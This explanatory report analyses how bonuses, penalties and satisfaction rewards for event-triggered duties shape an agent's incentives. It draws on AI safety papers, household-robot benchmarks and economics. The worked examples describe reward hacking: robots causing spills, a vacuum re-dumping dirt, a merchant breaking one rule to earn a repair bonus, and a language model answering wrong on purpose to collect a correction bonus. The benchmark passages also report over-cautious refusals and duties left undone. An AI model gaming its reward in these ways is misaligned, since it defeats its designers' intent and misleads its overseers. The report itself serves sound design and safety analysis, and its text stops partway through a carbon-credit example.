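# Rewarding or penalizing an AI agent for duties triggered by events: the incentives each creates

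## Duties that begin with an event, and how an agent is trained to meet them

An event-triggered duty is a requirement to do something, usually by a deadline, that takes effect only when a certain event occurs. For example, a household robot has no duty to mop the kitchen until something spills there, and then it must mop soon. Many of the duties people expect of a nurse or a night watchman have this form. A designer who trains a machine with rewards has to express the duty in numbers. The designer can reward the robot for wiping up a spill, penalize it for leaving one, or reward it for as long as it has not broken the rule. Each of these choices can also make the spill itself raise or lower the robot's total reward, which gives the robot a reason to cause spills or avoid them.

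A long-standing example is the fictional office-cleaning robot that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used throughout *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of how machine-learning systems can go wrong by accident. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, they write, it "might simply close its eyes" and never clean anything. If it earns reward for cleaning messes, it "may intentionally create work". Elsewhere in the paper, the robot disables its own vision or covers a mess with something it cannot see through. This is called reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the formal objective but defeats the designer's intent. The passage reports no experiment, but it illustrates how two natural ways of rewarding the same job can push in opposite directions, one towards fewer visible messes and the other towards more messes. The paper then discusses general causes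 and defences. It does not work out how large a reward would have to be before making a mess became worthwhile, or what a penalty for uncleaned messes would do.

### Reward, policy and discounting

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour so as to receive more. The number is the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for every situation, what to do in it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less in that total. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 3.5 today. The value of a state s under a given policy is then

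V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and E stands for the average over chance. The same arithmetic applies to fines. One that falls due at a distant deadline weighs less than one that falls due now.

The usual mathematical model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and the reward for taking it. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Standard algorithms rely on this restriction. Q-learning, for instance, estimates the total discounted reward expected from taking each action in each state, which makes sense only if the state contains everything that affects the reward.

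### Triggers, deadlines and kinds of obligation

The trigger is the event that brings a duty into force. Fulfilment is the response the duty calls for, and the deadline is the latest time at which that response still counts. The duty is open from the trigger until it is fulfilled or the deadline passes, whichever comes first.

Duties triggered by events differ in when the agent must meet them. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) train agents to follow social and legal norms, using three types of obligation taken from legal logic. A punctual obligation applies at the moment its trigger holds. For example, whenever the robot is carrying a knife, the blade must point down. A maintenance obligation, once triggered, requires a condition to hold at every step until the deadline. After washing the kitchen floor, for instance,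 the robot must keep the dog out until the floor is dry. An achievement obligation requires a condition to hold at least once before the deadline, as when the robot must wipe up a spill within ten minutes. Some tasks in *SPOC* (2026), a benchmark for household planners, are also of this type, giving the robot a set number of steps to switch off appliances that pose a fire risk.

An agent violates a maintenance obligation as soon as it lapses once, but it violates an achievement obligation only if it hasn't fulfilled it by the deadline. Until then, an agent that will neglect the obligation can look exactly like one that will fulfil it.

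An agent breaches a duty triggered by an event by failing to act, so a test that looks only for harmful actions would miss the breach. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for both harmful actions and failures to act. It put six vision-language models, which process images and text, in charge of a simulated house with a robot, cameras and networked devices. Each of the 20 tasks starts with a device alert or a resident's message, and hazards keep developing while the agent gathers evidence. In one task, a pan of oil catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm unless the agent switches off the stove. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 61.9%. Of the 122 failed episodes, 42 involved an intervention that the task forbade and 16 involved a failure to make a required one. Omissions were less common by that count, but one model accounted for half of them. Google's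 Gemma 4 31B made no forbidden interventions in the main tests, but it placed just one of the 20 emergency calls that its runs in the main house required, and it failed to stop the real leak every time. The count also excludes some omissions, since no model locked up the house after the resident left, yet one of the six is recorded as having missed no interventions.

The main tests in the same benchmark charged each action against a budget without showing the models the prices. When ElMallah and colleagues displayed the prices, Astra passed 10 tasks instead of 12, and Gemma passed 10 instead of 11. With one run per condition, a drop of one or two tasks could be chance, and these models were prompted rather than trained on the prices. Still, in one task Astra clearly weighed a duty against its price and left it undone. When a dryer cycle ended, it left the laundry in the drum and notified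 the resident, which it described as "the best inexpensive option".

Current models also err more often towards caution on other benchmarks. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed models sequences of frames from a robot's task and asked how it should respond. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 let the robot carry on in 3.4% of the cases that called for some safeguard, and held it back in 42.1% of those in which carrying on was right. The earlier *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attached an explicit trigger to every safety goal, so that switching on the stove, for example, activates the requirement to switch it off again. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. Most of that gap comes from precautions due before a risky step, of which GPT-4o met only 16.7%, compared with 81.5% of the goals that a risky step had triggered. The simulation contains only changes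 that the agent itself causes, so it cannot test how an agent responds to a spill that somebody else makes.

### Why the reward depends on the past

Suppose the designer wants to fine the robot for any puddle that has lain for more than ten minutes. Whether a fine is due depends on when the spill happened, and a camera image of the puddle doesn't show that. A payment for mopping has the same problem. The robot earns it for mopping up a spill but not for mopping a clean floor, and once the floor is dry the two cases look alike. The right reward depends on history, which makes it non-Markovian. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards.

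*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should make coffee only when someone has asked for it. If its state holds no record of past requests, the robot may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much the coffee costs. A cleaning robot with no record of spills could likewise learn to mop all day or not at all. The remedy in the coffee example is to add one variable to the state that records whether an order is still waiting to be served.

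Temporal logic offers a systematic way to find the extra variable. It is a language for statements about sequences of moments, with operators such as □ ("at every step from now on"), ◇ ("at some step from now on") and U ("until"). A fourth operator, R ("release"), suits deadlines: "p R q" means that q has to hold up to and including the first step at which p holds, and throughout if p never does. The duty to wipe up a spill becomes

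□( spill → ( wiped R ¬deadline ) )

In words, the rule is that whenever there is a spill, the floor must be wiped before the deadline. The general pattern is "always, if trigger then response before deadline". Neufeld and colleagues give a formula of this kind for each type of obligation, and *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the matching descriptions of a violation.

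| Obligation | Holds when | Broken when |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | □(trigger → condition) | ◇(trigger ∧ ¬condition) |
| Maintenance | □(trigger → (deadline R condition)) | ◇(trigger ∧ (¬deadline U ¬condition)) |
| Achievement | □(trigger → (response R ¬deadline)) | ◇(trigger ∧ (¬response U deadline)) |

Under the exact wording, a response at the same step as the deadline is too late. If the run ends before the deadline with the puddle still on the floor, the achievement formula counts as satisfied, because no deadline has passed. A designer who doesn't want this has to treat the end of the run as a deadline too. A deadline can also be an event instead of a clock time. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah and colleagues put no time limit in their formulas, and switching off the stove is too late once the oil reaches its ignition temperature.

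### Adding the state of the duty to what the agent observes

To train an agent on such a formula, the designer first translates it into a finite automaton, a device that is in exactly one of a few states and moves between them according to what has just happened. The spill formula requires three states: *no duty*, *open duty* and *violated*. A spill moves the automaton from *no duty* to *open duty*. It returns to *no duty* if the robot wipes the floor in time and moves to *violated* if the deadline arrives first. When nothing relevant happens, it stays in its current state.

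At every step, a sensor or labelling program determines which of the facts "spill", "wiped" and "deadline" are true, and the automaton moves accordingly. The designer then adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes, so the robot receives "in the kitchen, holding the mop, open duty" instead of just "in the kitchen, holding the mop". Finally, the designer attaches the reward to the automaton's moves, such as a penalty for moving from *open duty* to *violated*. The reward now depends only on the enlarged state and the action, so Q-learning and similar methods work again, and the robot can learn to mop when a duty is open and to leave the mop alone otherwise.

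*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for adding temporal-logic rewards to an existing agent. The method builds on a theorem that the enlarged process is equivalent to the original, meaning that every policy for either has a counterpart for the other that earns the same rewards. The paper also shows that the agent need not observe the facts in the formula. In its example, a robot must serve each guest at a party exactly one drink and one snack, and nothing containing alcohol to guests who are under-age. The robot does not observe the guests' ages or what each guest has already been served. It receives the automaton's state, and the paper notes that without this it could not act differently at different stages of the task.

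Three states are enough only if the agent can observe how close the deadline is. If the deadline is a ten-minute timer that starts with the spill, the state must also include the minutes remaining, because otherwise the deadline's arrival depends on past events that the state doesn't record. Tracking several duties at once also multiplies the number of states. Ten independent duties with three states each make the original set about 59,000 times larger, and in their 2026 paper Neufeld and colleagues use neural networks, which estimate values without storing one for every state.

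A rule that begins with "always" stays broken once the agent has broken it, so the automaton would never leave the *violated* state and would not record a second neglected spill. Neufeld and colleagues therefore return the automaton to its initial state after the agent violates a punctual or achievement obligation. After the agent violates a maintenance obligation, they return the automaton to the state it was in just before the violation, because the agent can go on violating the duty for as long as the duty is in force. If the dog walks several steps across the wet floor, for example, each step counts as a violation.

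### A robot, a spill and three ways to pay

A simple case is enough to compare the incentives. A robot does housework in steps and earns some reward for it. A spill may happen at any step, with a chance that depends partly on the people and pets in the house and partly on the robot's own behavior, such as how full it pours the glasses and how fast it carries the tray. After a spill, the robot has a duty to wipe the floor before a deadline. Wiping has a response cost, c, which covers the effort and the housework reward the robot forgoes in the meantime. If the deadline passes, a person wipes the floor and the robot's duty ends.

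A duty's encoding is the rule that turns it into reward. Under the bonus encoding, the robot receives b when it fulfils a triggered duty. Under the penalty encoding, it loses p when a triggered duty goes unfulfilled. Under the satisfaction encoding, it receives r at every step where the conditional rule holds. The rule "if there is a spill, wipe it up in time" also holds when there has been no spill, so the robot receives r then too. Leaving aside the ordinary reward for housework, the robot's result at each kind of step is as follows.

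| Step | Bonus | Penalty | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spill, no duty | 0 | 0 | r |
| Duty open, floor not yet wiped | 0 | 0 | r |
| Robot wipes the floor in time | b − c | −c | r − c |
| Deadline passes, floor unwiped | 0 | −p | 0 |

The designer chooses b, p or r, and usually has little say over c. If large enough, any of b, p and r can make wiping the better option once the floor is wet. But the robot's choices also affect whether the floor gets wet, and its incentive there depends on the difference between the rows that follow a spill and the row without one. This difference, called the trigger value, is how much better or worse off the agent expects to be because the trigger occurred.

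## What the triggering event is worth to the agent

A short calculation from the table of payments gives the trigger value. The calculation is this report's own, but economists have reached a closely related result about people who face rewards and fines.

Suppose a spill has just happened. The robot can try to wipe it up or ignore it. An attempt costs c and fails with probability f, perhaps because the stain is stubborn or another job holds the robot up past the deadline. If the attempt succeeds, the robot receives b. If it fails, the robot has spent c and loses p as well. If the robot ignores the spill, it saves c and loses p for certain. The two options are worth

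attempt: (1 − f)b − fp − c

ignore: −p

A designer who uses only a bonus sets p to zero, and one who uses only a penalty sets b to zero. The robot attempts the job when an attempt is worth more than −p, which simplifies to

(1 − f)(b + p) > c

The trigger value T is the larger of the two amounts, since the robot takes the better option:

T = max{ (1 − f)b − fp − c, −p }

A step with no spill and no duty gives zero reward, so T is also the difference in reward between having the spill and not having it. This assumes that the robot afterwards returns to the same housework, with the same expected future reward, as if the floor had stayed dry. It also ignores discounting for now.

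### Compliance depends on the sum, the trigger value on the difference

A robot that never fails (f = 0) mops a wet floor whenever b + p exceeds c. A bonus of 10, a penalty of 10, or 5 of each therefore gives it the same incentive to mop. But for a robot that does mop, the trigger value is b − c, which does not depend on the penalty.

Let c be 4. With a bonus of 10, a spill is worth +6 to the robot. If the robot gives up 1 to cause a spill, for example by overfilling a glass, it nets 5 each time. With a penalty of 10 and no bonus, a spill is worth −4, and the robot will give up as much as 4 to prevent one. It might pour more carefully or refuse to carry drinks at all.

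Often the robot can only change how likely a spill is. Suppose hurrying with the tray saves 0.3 of housework reward and raises the chance of a spill by ten percentage points. The robot with the penalty would lose 0.4 on average from the extra spills, which is more than it would save, so it walks. The robot with the bonus would gain 0.3 from the time saved and an average of 0.6 from the extra spills, so it hurries.

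Bonus and penalty are therefore interchangeable only where the agent cannot influence the trigger. If a test script spills water at fixed moments, both robots will mop equally well, and the test will not show that one gains from spills while the other loses. The satisfaction encoding has the same effect on the trigger value as a penalty of size r. Compared with a dry floor, wiping lowers the robot's reward by c, and ignoring the spill forfeits r once.

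Economists call rewards and penalties carrots and sticks. In their handbook chapter *Carrots vs. Sticks*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017) start from the same equivalence, that a $100 reward and a $100 fine will both induce an effort that costs someone $99. But someone who makes a $90 effort to escape a $100 fine ends up $90 poorer (−c), while someone who makes it for a $100 reward ends up $10 richer (b − c). They infer that rewards draw people into the regulated activity and penalties drive them out of it.

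*The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, by De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, shows that adjusting the base price can make a penalty and a bonus fully equivalent. A building contract at $100 with a $9 penalty for lateness pays the same as one at $91 with a $9 bonus for punctuality. A robot normally receives no base payment for a spill, but a designer could add one. If the robot received 10 whenever a spill occurred, whatever it did next, a penalty of 10 for neglecting its duty would become a bonus of 10 for fulfilling it.

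The legal duty to rescue is also triggered by an event, and it has raised the same concern. As De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci summarize the literature, Landes and Posner argued in 1978 that penalizing people who fail to rescue others may keep potential rescuers away from places where someone might need them. Levmore observed in 1986 that where the law introduces such penalties, it often introduces rewards too, and argued that both are needed to balance the incentives over the long term. These arguments are theoretical, and Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest acknowledge that most of the effects in their chapter remain empirically untested.

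Some of the differences that economists find between rewards and penalties matter much less for a trained agent. One advantage of penalties is that a threat doesn't have to be carried out when people obey it, so it can be used again, whereas every act of compliance uses up a reward. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) call this the multiplication effect in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*. A designer training a robot has no reward budget to protect, since the reward is only a number. Risk-averse people also react more strongly to an uncertain penalty than to an equally likely reward of the same size, but a standard reinforcement-learning agent maximizes an average and is indifferent to risk. The incentive to cause or avoid the triggering event remains, because it depends only on the size of the rewards and penalties.

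### When attempts can fail

A robot that always succeeds never incurs the penalty, so a penalty of 100 gives the same trigger value as a penalty of 10. But if one attempt in five fails, a penalty of 10 gives a trigger value of −6 (4 for effort plus an expected penalty of 2), and a penalty of 100 gives −24. The table shows the trigger value for several encodings, all with c = 4 and a robot that attempts the job.

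| Bonus b | Penalty p | Trigger value, no failures | Trigger value, one in five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +6 | +4 |
| 0 | 10 | −4 | −6 |
| 0 | 100 | −4 | −24 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | −2.8 |
| 7.5 | 10 | +3.5 | 0 |

At this failure rate, any penalty above 5 is enough to make the robot try to mop. If a designer who finds puddles on the floor raises the penalty from 10 to 100, the robot has no new reason to mop, unless extra effort could make failure less likely. The increase also quadruples what the robot will give up to keep the duty from arising.

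*Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about people who can opt out of a regulated activity. Compliance depends on the sum of the bonus b and the penalty p, but for people who would comply, a larger bonus encourages taking part and a larger penalty discourages it. The risk in this model comes from the regulator, who sometimes mistakes compliance for violation. In the notation used here, with q for the chance that the regulator judges correctly, a participant complies when (2q − 1)(b + p) exceeds the cost of compliance. Someone who would comply takes part only if the activity's own benefit, plus qb − (1 − q)p, exceeds that cost.

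In their worked example, a regulator inspects everyone and is right three times in four. The cost of complying is spread evenly across people from 0 to 1. Some people gain 1.5 from the activity and others only 0.5. With a fine of 1, half of the high-benefit group comply and half break the rule, while a quarter of the low-benefit group comply and the rest stay out of the activity. When the fine doubles, the whole high-benefit group complies and the whole low-benefit group stays out. If the low-benefit group makes up more than two thirds of the population, the heavier fine reduces the number of people who comply.

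In the model, a regulator can also mistake violation for compliance, a possibility the robot's formula leaves out. When Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov replace the fine of 1 with a reward of 1, the high-benefit group behaves as before. Everyone in the low-benefit group now takes part, but half of them break the rule and still have a one-in-four chance of getting the reward.

The same could happen with the robot if a camera judges whether the floor is clean and is right 75% of the time. With a bonus of 10, the robot earns 2.5 on average if it leaves the puddle and 7.5 minus the effort if it wipes it up. If the effort is 6, wiping is worth only 1.5, so the robot does better by leaving the puddle, and it gains an average of 2.5 from every spill. If the camera made no errors, a robot that ignored its duty could never gain from the trigger.

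### Setting the trigger value to zero

To make the robot indifferent to spills, the designer can choose the bonus so that an attempt is worth exactly nothing:

b = (c + fp) / (1 − f)

If attempts never fail, this gives b = c, a bonus that just offsets the effort. The penalty must still be above zero, because otherwise wiping and ignoring would both be worth zero and the robot would have no reason to prefer wiping. With any positive penalty, it wipes the floor and the trigger value stays at zero. If one attempt in five fails and the penalty is 10, the bonus has to rise to 7.5 to offset the occasional penalty as well as the effort.

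The two payments can thus control two decisions, whether to respond and whether to let the event happen. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov show that a third payment adds nothing. Instead of paying everyone who takes part a fixed subsidy, a regulator could raise the reward and lower the penalty by the same amount. A fixed charge is equivalent to lowering the reward and raising the penalty by the amount of the charge. Suppose the robot receives a bonus of 10 for wiping but pays 6 whenever a spill occurs. It then nets 0 if it wipes and −6 if it does not, just as it would with a bonus of 4 and a penalty of 6. Their proof assumes that the regulator always observes who takes part, which for the robot would mean that no spill goes undetected.

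Neutrality is sensitive to mistakes about the failure rate. For a robot that attempts the job, the trigger value can be rewritten as

T = b − c − f(b + p)

An error in the failure rate f therefore shifts the trigger value by that error times b + p, the same sum that secures compliance. With a bonus of 7.5 and a penalty of 10, a robot that fails 10% of the time instead of the assumed 20% gains 1.75 from each spill, and one that fails 30% of the time loses 1.75. With a penalty of 100, the neutral bonus would be 30, and the same errors would shift the trigger value by 13. Setting the penalty higher as a safety margin thus makes neutrality harder to achieve. Training also makes it harder, because a robot that gets better at mopping fails less often, and a bonus that was neutral at the start then gives it a reason to cause spills.

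A trigger value of zero is not always best. A neutral robot saves its 0.3 by hurrying with the tray, because it loses nothing from the extra spills, but the household would rather have it walk. A negative trigger value helps here, as long as the robot responds by pouring carefully and not by staying out of the kitchen. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest credit Wittman's *Liability for Harm or Restitution for Benefit?* (1984) with the rule of thumb that activities should be rewarded when they benefit others and penalized when they harm them. By that rule, a penalty suits spills, which nobody wants more of. A bonus suits the duty to answer a visitor's question, since a robot that faces only a penalty has a reason to avoid visitors.

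Pollution is economists' standard example of a reward that encourages the harm it is meant to reduce. According to Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, a tax on emissions and an equal subsidy for cutting them are both efficient in the short run, but over time the subsidy attracts too many new firms to the polluting industry, and total emissions can end up higher than with no subsidy. Economists disagree about whether taxes are always better. In *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges*, Plott and Mestelman (1968) present a model with incomplete information in which subsidies give the optimal result and taxes do not, and they conclude that such rankings depend on the details of each model. Similarly, the robot's arithmetic gives only the direction of the incentive each payment creates. Whether that incentive does more good than harm depends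 on the event and on what else the robot can do about it.

### Cheap spills and expensive ones

A single bonus can't exactly offset the effort of every cleanup when some take more effort than others. Suppose half of all spills are water on tiles, which takes effort equal to 1 unit of reward to wipe up, and half are oil on a rug, which takes 7. The average is 4, so the designer sets the bonus at 4 and adds a penalty of 10 to make sure the robot cleans up both. If attempts never fail, as before, a water spill is worth +3 to the robot and an oil spill −3.

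The average trigger value is zero, but the robot is not indifferent to spills, because it can influence which ones it encounters. If tipping over a glass of water reduces its reward by 1, it still nets 2 each time, and it will give up as much as 3 to keep away from the oil. No single bonus makes both kinds of spill neutral. A bonus of 7 makes oil neutral and water worth +6, while a bonus of 1 makes water neutral and oil worth −6. Changing the penalty does not help either, since it drops out of the trigger value when attempts never fail.

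The response cost can also vary for the same puddle. It may be 1 when the robot is idle and 7 when it is cooking, because it includes the housework the robot gives up to wipe the puddle up. With a bonus of 4, the robot gains by spilling water when it is idle and by taking extra care to avoid spills when it is busy. Variation in the failure rate can have the same effect, because a bonus that is neutral on average still gives the robot a net gain on easy jobs.

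Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest describe the same selection among people. Rewards most strongly attract those who can comply most cheaply, and penalties most strongly deter those for whom compliance is most expensive. If the authority knows each person's cost, it can offer each a reward that just covers it, leaving no one with a gain. Tailoring penalties doesn't reduce people's losses in the same way. In their example, compliance costs one person $80 and another $90. Both comply whether the fines are $100 each or $81 and $91, so they pay no fines and lose only their compliance costs. Likewise, with no bonus, penalties of 2 for water and 8 for oil would give the robot trigger values of −1 and −7, the same as under a uniform penalty of 10.

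A designer who wants neutrality across different spills therefore has to vary the bonus, which requires knowing the cost of each job. One main argument for rewards in De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci is that, when people's costs are unknown, penalties would punish those who cannot comply at a reasonable cost. But not knowing costs also leads to a uniform reward, which overpays people with low costs. Overpayment may be harmless if the agent cannot influence the trigger, but otherwise it gives the agent an incentive to produce the low-cost cases.

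### When the bonus or the penalty comes late

Discounting matters when effort and payment fall at different times. Suppose the robot wipes the floor now and receives the bonus k steps later, after an inspection. With no failures, wiping is worth γᵏb − c. Using the earlier figures of γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10 ten steps away, the bonus is worth about 3.5 now, less than the effort of 4. A robot with that bonus and no penalty would leave the floor wet and have no reason to cause spills.

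The designer has to raise the bonus to c/γᵏ, about 11.5 in this case, to keep the trigger value at zero. If a bonus of 4 came ten steps late, and a penalty still made the robot wipe the floor at once, each spill would be worth about −2.6. The robot would then have a reason to avoid the duty, even though the bonus covers the effort before discounting.

With a penalty, delay also affects when the robot acts. Suppose a penalty of 10 falls due ten steps after the spill, the effort of wiping counts as a loss of 4 whenever the robot does it, and there is no bonus. At the moment of the spill, the discounted penalty is only about 3.5, less than the loss from wiping immediately, so the robot does best to wait. Nine steps later, with the deadline one step away, the discounted penalty is 9 and the robot wipes the floor. Discounted back to the moment of the spill, the effort counts as a loss of about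 1.5, so the trigger value is about −1.5 instead of −4. If the robot instead receives a bonus of 10 as soon as it finishes, it wipes the floor at once, because each step of waiting takes a tenth off the net gain of 6.

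## Bonuses for fulfilment: causing the event in order to respond to it

If the robot gains a bonus of 10 for responding to a spill and loses 4 by responding, each spill leaves it 6 better off. That gives it a reason to manufacture the trigger, which means causing the event or letting it happen in order to collect the bonus. The case that robots would do this rests mostly on arithmetic and thought experiments. There is better evidence for people and companies, most of it from a carbon-credit scheme that paid chemical plants to destroy a waste gas.

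### Ways to get more paid events

The most direct way for a robot to earn more bonuses for cleaning up spills is to cause them, for example by overfilling a glass. It can also fail to prevent them. If it sees a glass at the edge of the table and rolls past, it saves the effort of moving the glass.

Other ways to earn a larger bonus depend on what the designer counts. If the bonus grows with the amount of liquid mopped up, the robot gains by letting a puddle spread before it starts. If the bonus is a fixed sum per puddle, the robot gains by wiping a stripe through the middle of a large one and then cleaning the two halves as separate jobs. Switching between these measures removes one incentive but creates the other. Where some events take less work than others, the robot can favour the easier ones, such as water on tiles.

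A simple compliance score can hide all of this. Suppose two spills a day happen by accident and the robot wipes up only one, a compliance rate of 50%. If it then causes eight more a day and wipes up all eight, it meets nine duties out of ten and its score rises to 90%. But the floor is wet far more often, and the robot still neglects one accidental spill a day.

### When it pays

The agent must first have some influence over the event. Partial influence is enough, as with the robot that hurries with the tray.

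The payment must also cover the whole cost of the exercise. Let m be what the robot gives up to bring about a spill. A robot that never fails at mopping gains from causing one if

b > c + m

and if attempts can fail, the trigger value T takes the place of b − c, so the condition becomes T > m. When the robot merely fails to prevent a spill, m may be zero or negative, because carelessness saves effort.

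These two conditions are enough for a single manufactured spill. If the bonus is available again after every cleanup, the robot may do better to give up housework altogether. To see when, it helps to separate effort from lost housework, which c and m have so far lumped together. Suppose one cycle of spilling and wiping takes n steps and costs e in effort, with the bonus and the effort both counted at the last step. Housework earns h per step. Then the two ways of spending the future are worth

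cycling: γⁿ⁻¹(b − e) / (1 − γⁿ)

housework: h / (1 − γ)

The first expression adds up a net payment of b − e that arrives every n steps, and the second adds up h at every step.

The earlier figures fit this pattern if housework earns 1 per step, spilling takes one step, and wiping takes three steps and 1 unit of effort. Causing the spill then reduces the robot's reward by 1 and responding reduces it by 4, as before. With a bonus of 10 and γ = 0.9, endless cycling is worth about 19.1 and endless housework is worth 10. The robot would prefer housework only if it earned more than about 1.9 per step. One cycle followed by endless housework is worth only about 3.1 more than housework alone, so most of the advantage of cycling comes from repetition.

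Because the bonus comes at the end of each cycle, a shortsighted robot values the cycle less. At a discount factor of γ = 0.5, cycling is worth 1.2 and housework 2, so the robot keeps doing its job. Designers usually choose a high discount factor so that an agent will work towards distant goals, but this also makes it worthwhile for the robot to set up a spill now for a bonus later.

A positive gain doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the cycle during training. The agent first has to stumble on the whole sequence, starting with tipping the glass, or work out that the sequence would increase its reward.

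### The vacuum cleaner that brings in its own dirt

Russell and Norvig (1995) warn of this cycle in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. They suggest that a plausible measure of a vacuuming agent's success is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they add that "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning" and quickly clean it up for a good score. They note that the designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder than weighing the dirt.

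Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota describe a version in which the agent needs no outside supply of dirt. A rational vacuum judged on "suck up the most dirt" would suck up the dirt, dump it back on the floor and suck it up again. This case meets every condition for manufacturing the trigger, because the agent controls the dirt, dumping it takes almost no effort, and the same dirt can earn the reward any number of times.

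Neither text reports an experiment, and the result depends on what the measure counts. In the course code for the University of Washington's *The Vacuum World*, the agent gets 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, loses 1 for each step and loses 1,000 if it doesn't return home. The program counts the pieces of dirt inside the agent, so this measure differs from the one the textbook warns about, though the two sound alike. If an agent could drop a piece and pick it up again, the piece would still count only once, and the agent would have wasted the steps. Rewarding the net amount of dirt collected, instead of each act of collecting, removes the gain from collecting the same dirt again, but it would not remove the gain from carrying in fresh dirt from the garden.

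### When breaking one rule opens a paid duty

Some duties arise only because the agent has broken another rule. For example, someone who wrongly damages a neighbor's fence ought to repair it. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. A bonus for fulfilling such a duty is especially problematic, because the agent can usually break the first rule whenever it likes and then earn the bonus by fulfilling the duty that results.

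Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent on such a pair of rules, using only penalties, in a game about a travelling merchant. The merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market. In dangerous areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, try to escape (which never works), or end the attack by unloading its goods. Under the "pacifist" rules, the merchant should keep out of dangerous areas, and if attacked in one, it should unload and not fight. The penalty is 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload during an attack. After training, a merchant whose road led through a dangerous area unloaded when attacked. It then went around the next dangerous area, where it had a choice, even though the riskier route offered more resources.

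Suppose a bonus of 120 for unloading replaces the penalty of 120 for not unloading. Let L be the merchant's other losses from entering danger and unloading, mainly the lost sale of its goods, minus any extra resources the dangerous route offers. The merchant's options, measured against going around, are as follows.

| Choice | Penalty of 120 | Bonus of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Go around the danger | 0 | 0 |
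| Enter and unload | −5 − L | 115 − L |

Once bandits attack, both versions give the merchant the same incentive to unload, because unloading scores 120 points more than not unloading. But at the fork in the road, the merchant facing the penalty goes around unless the dangerous route offers enough extra to outweigh the 5 points and the lost goods. With the bonus, whenever L is below 115, the merchant takes the dangerous route, which breaks the first rule, and then obeys the second.

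The merchant's loss depends on what it is carrying. In a smaller map that Neufeld and colleagues work through by hand, each resource sells for 100 at the market. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the market ten steps away, that sale is worth about 35 now. A merchant with three items would give up about 105 and still come out 10 ahead, ignoring the game's own penalty for unloading outside the market. With four items, it would lose more than the bonus. It therefore gains most by seeking out bandits before it has gathered much, another case of an agent choosing the events it loses least by fixing.

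The merchant cannot backtrack, so it cannot return to the same bandits for another bonus. But if the designer reset the automaton after each bonus, as Neufeld and colleagues do after each violation, the merchant could earn the bonus again at every dangerous area on the road.

In general, if v is the penalty for breaking the first rule, violating and repairing beats complying when

b > v + L

The designer can prevent this by raising v. In the merchant's case, a penalty of 120 for entering danger would cancel the bonus whatever the merchant was carrying, as long as the dangerous route offered nothing extra. This remedy is simple because the trigger is the agent's own violation. To penalize the robot for spills, the designer would first have to distinguish the robot's spills from the dog's.

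### Paying a language model to correct itself

A language model that answers a question, reviews its answer and tries again has a similar pair of duties. The first answer should be right, and if it isn't, the second should correct it. A designer who wants to encourage correction might reward improvement from the first answer to the second.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the improvement bonus is α times the change in score from the first answer to the second. One designer adds this bonus to the score of the final answer only, while another adds it to the scores of both answers.

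| First answer | Second answer | Final score plus bonus | Both scores plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| Right | Wrong | −α | 1 − α |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

If only the final answer counts, a model that knows the answer earns more by getting it wrong first, however small the bonus. If both answers count, it earns more this way only when α is above 1. Scoring the first answer works like the merchant's penalty for entering danger, because the violation itself then loses reward.

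A deliberately wrong answer takes a model almost no effort to write, and every new question offers another bonus, so a model can easily create the trigger. But the table shows only the incentive. Whether a model learns to exploit it depends on what it tries during training and how often it can tell a right answer from a wrong one before anybody scores it. A model could also take a related shortcut without sabotage, by putting less work into the first answer and saving its effort for the second, just as the robot can leave a glass at the edge of the table.

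### Carbon credits for destroying a waste gas

The Kyoto Protocol's clean development mechanism, or CDM, let industrialized countries use credits from projects that cut greenhouse gases in developing countries. Some projects were at factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. The process also produces HFC-23, a waste gas with about 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. A factory that burned the HFC-23 earned a credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it kept out of the air. In the terms used for the robot, making the gas was the trigger, burning it was the response and the credits were the bonus.

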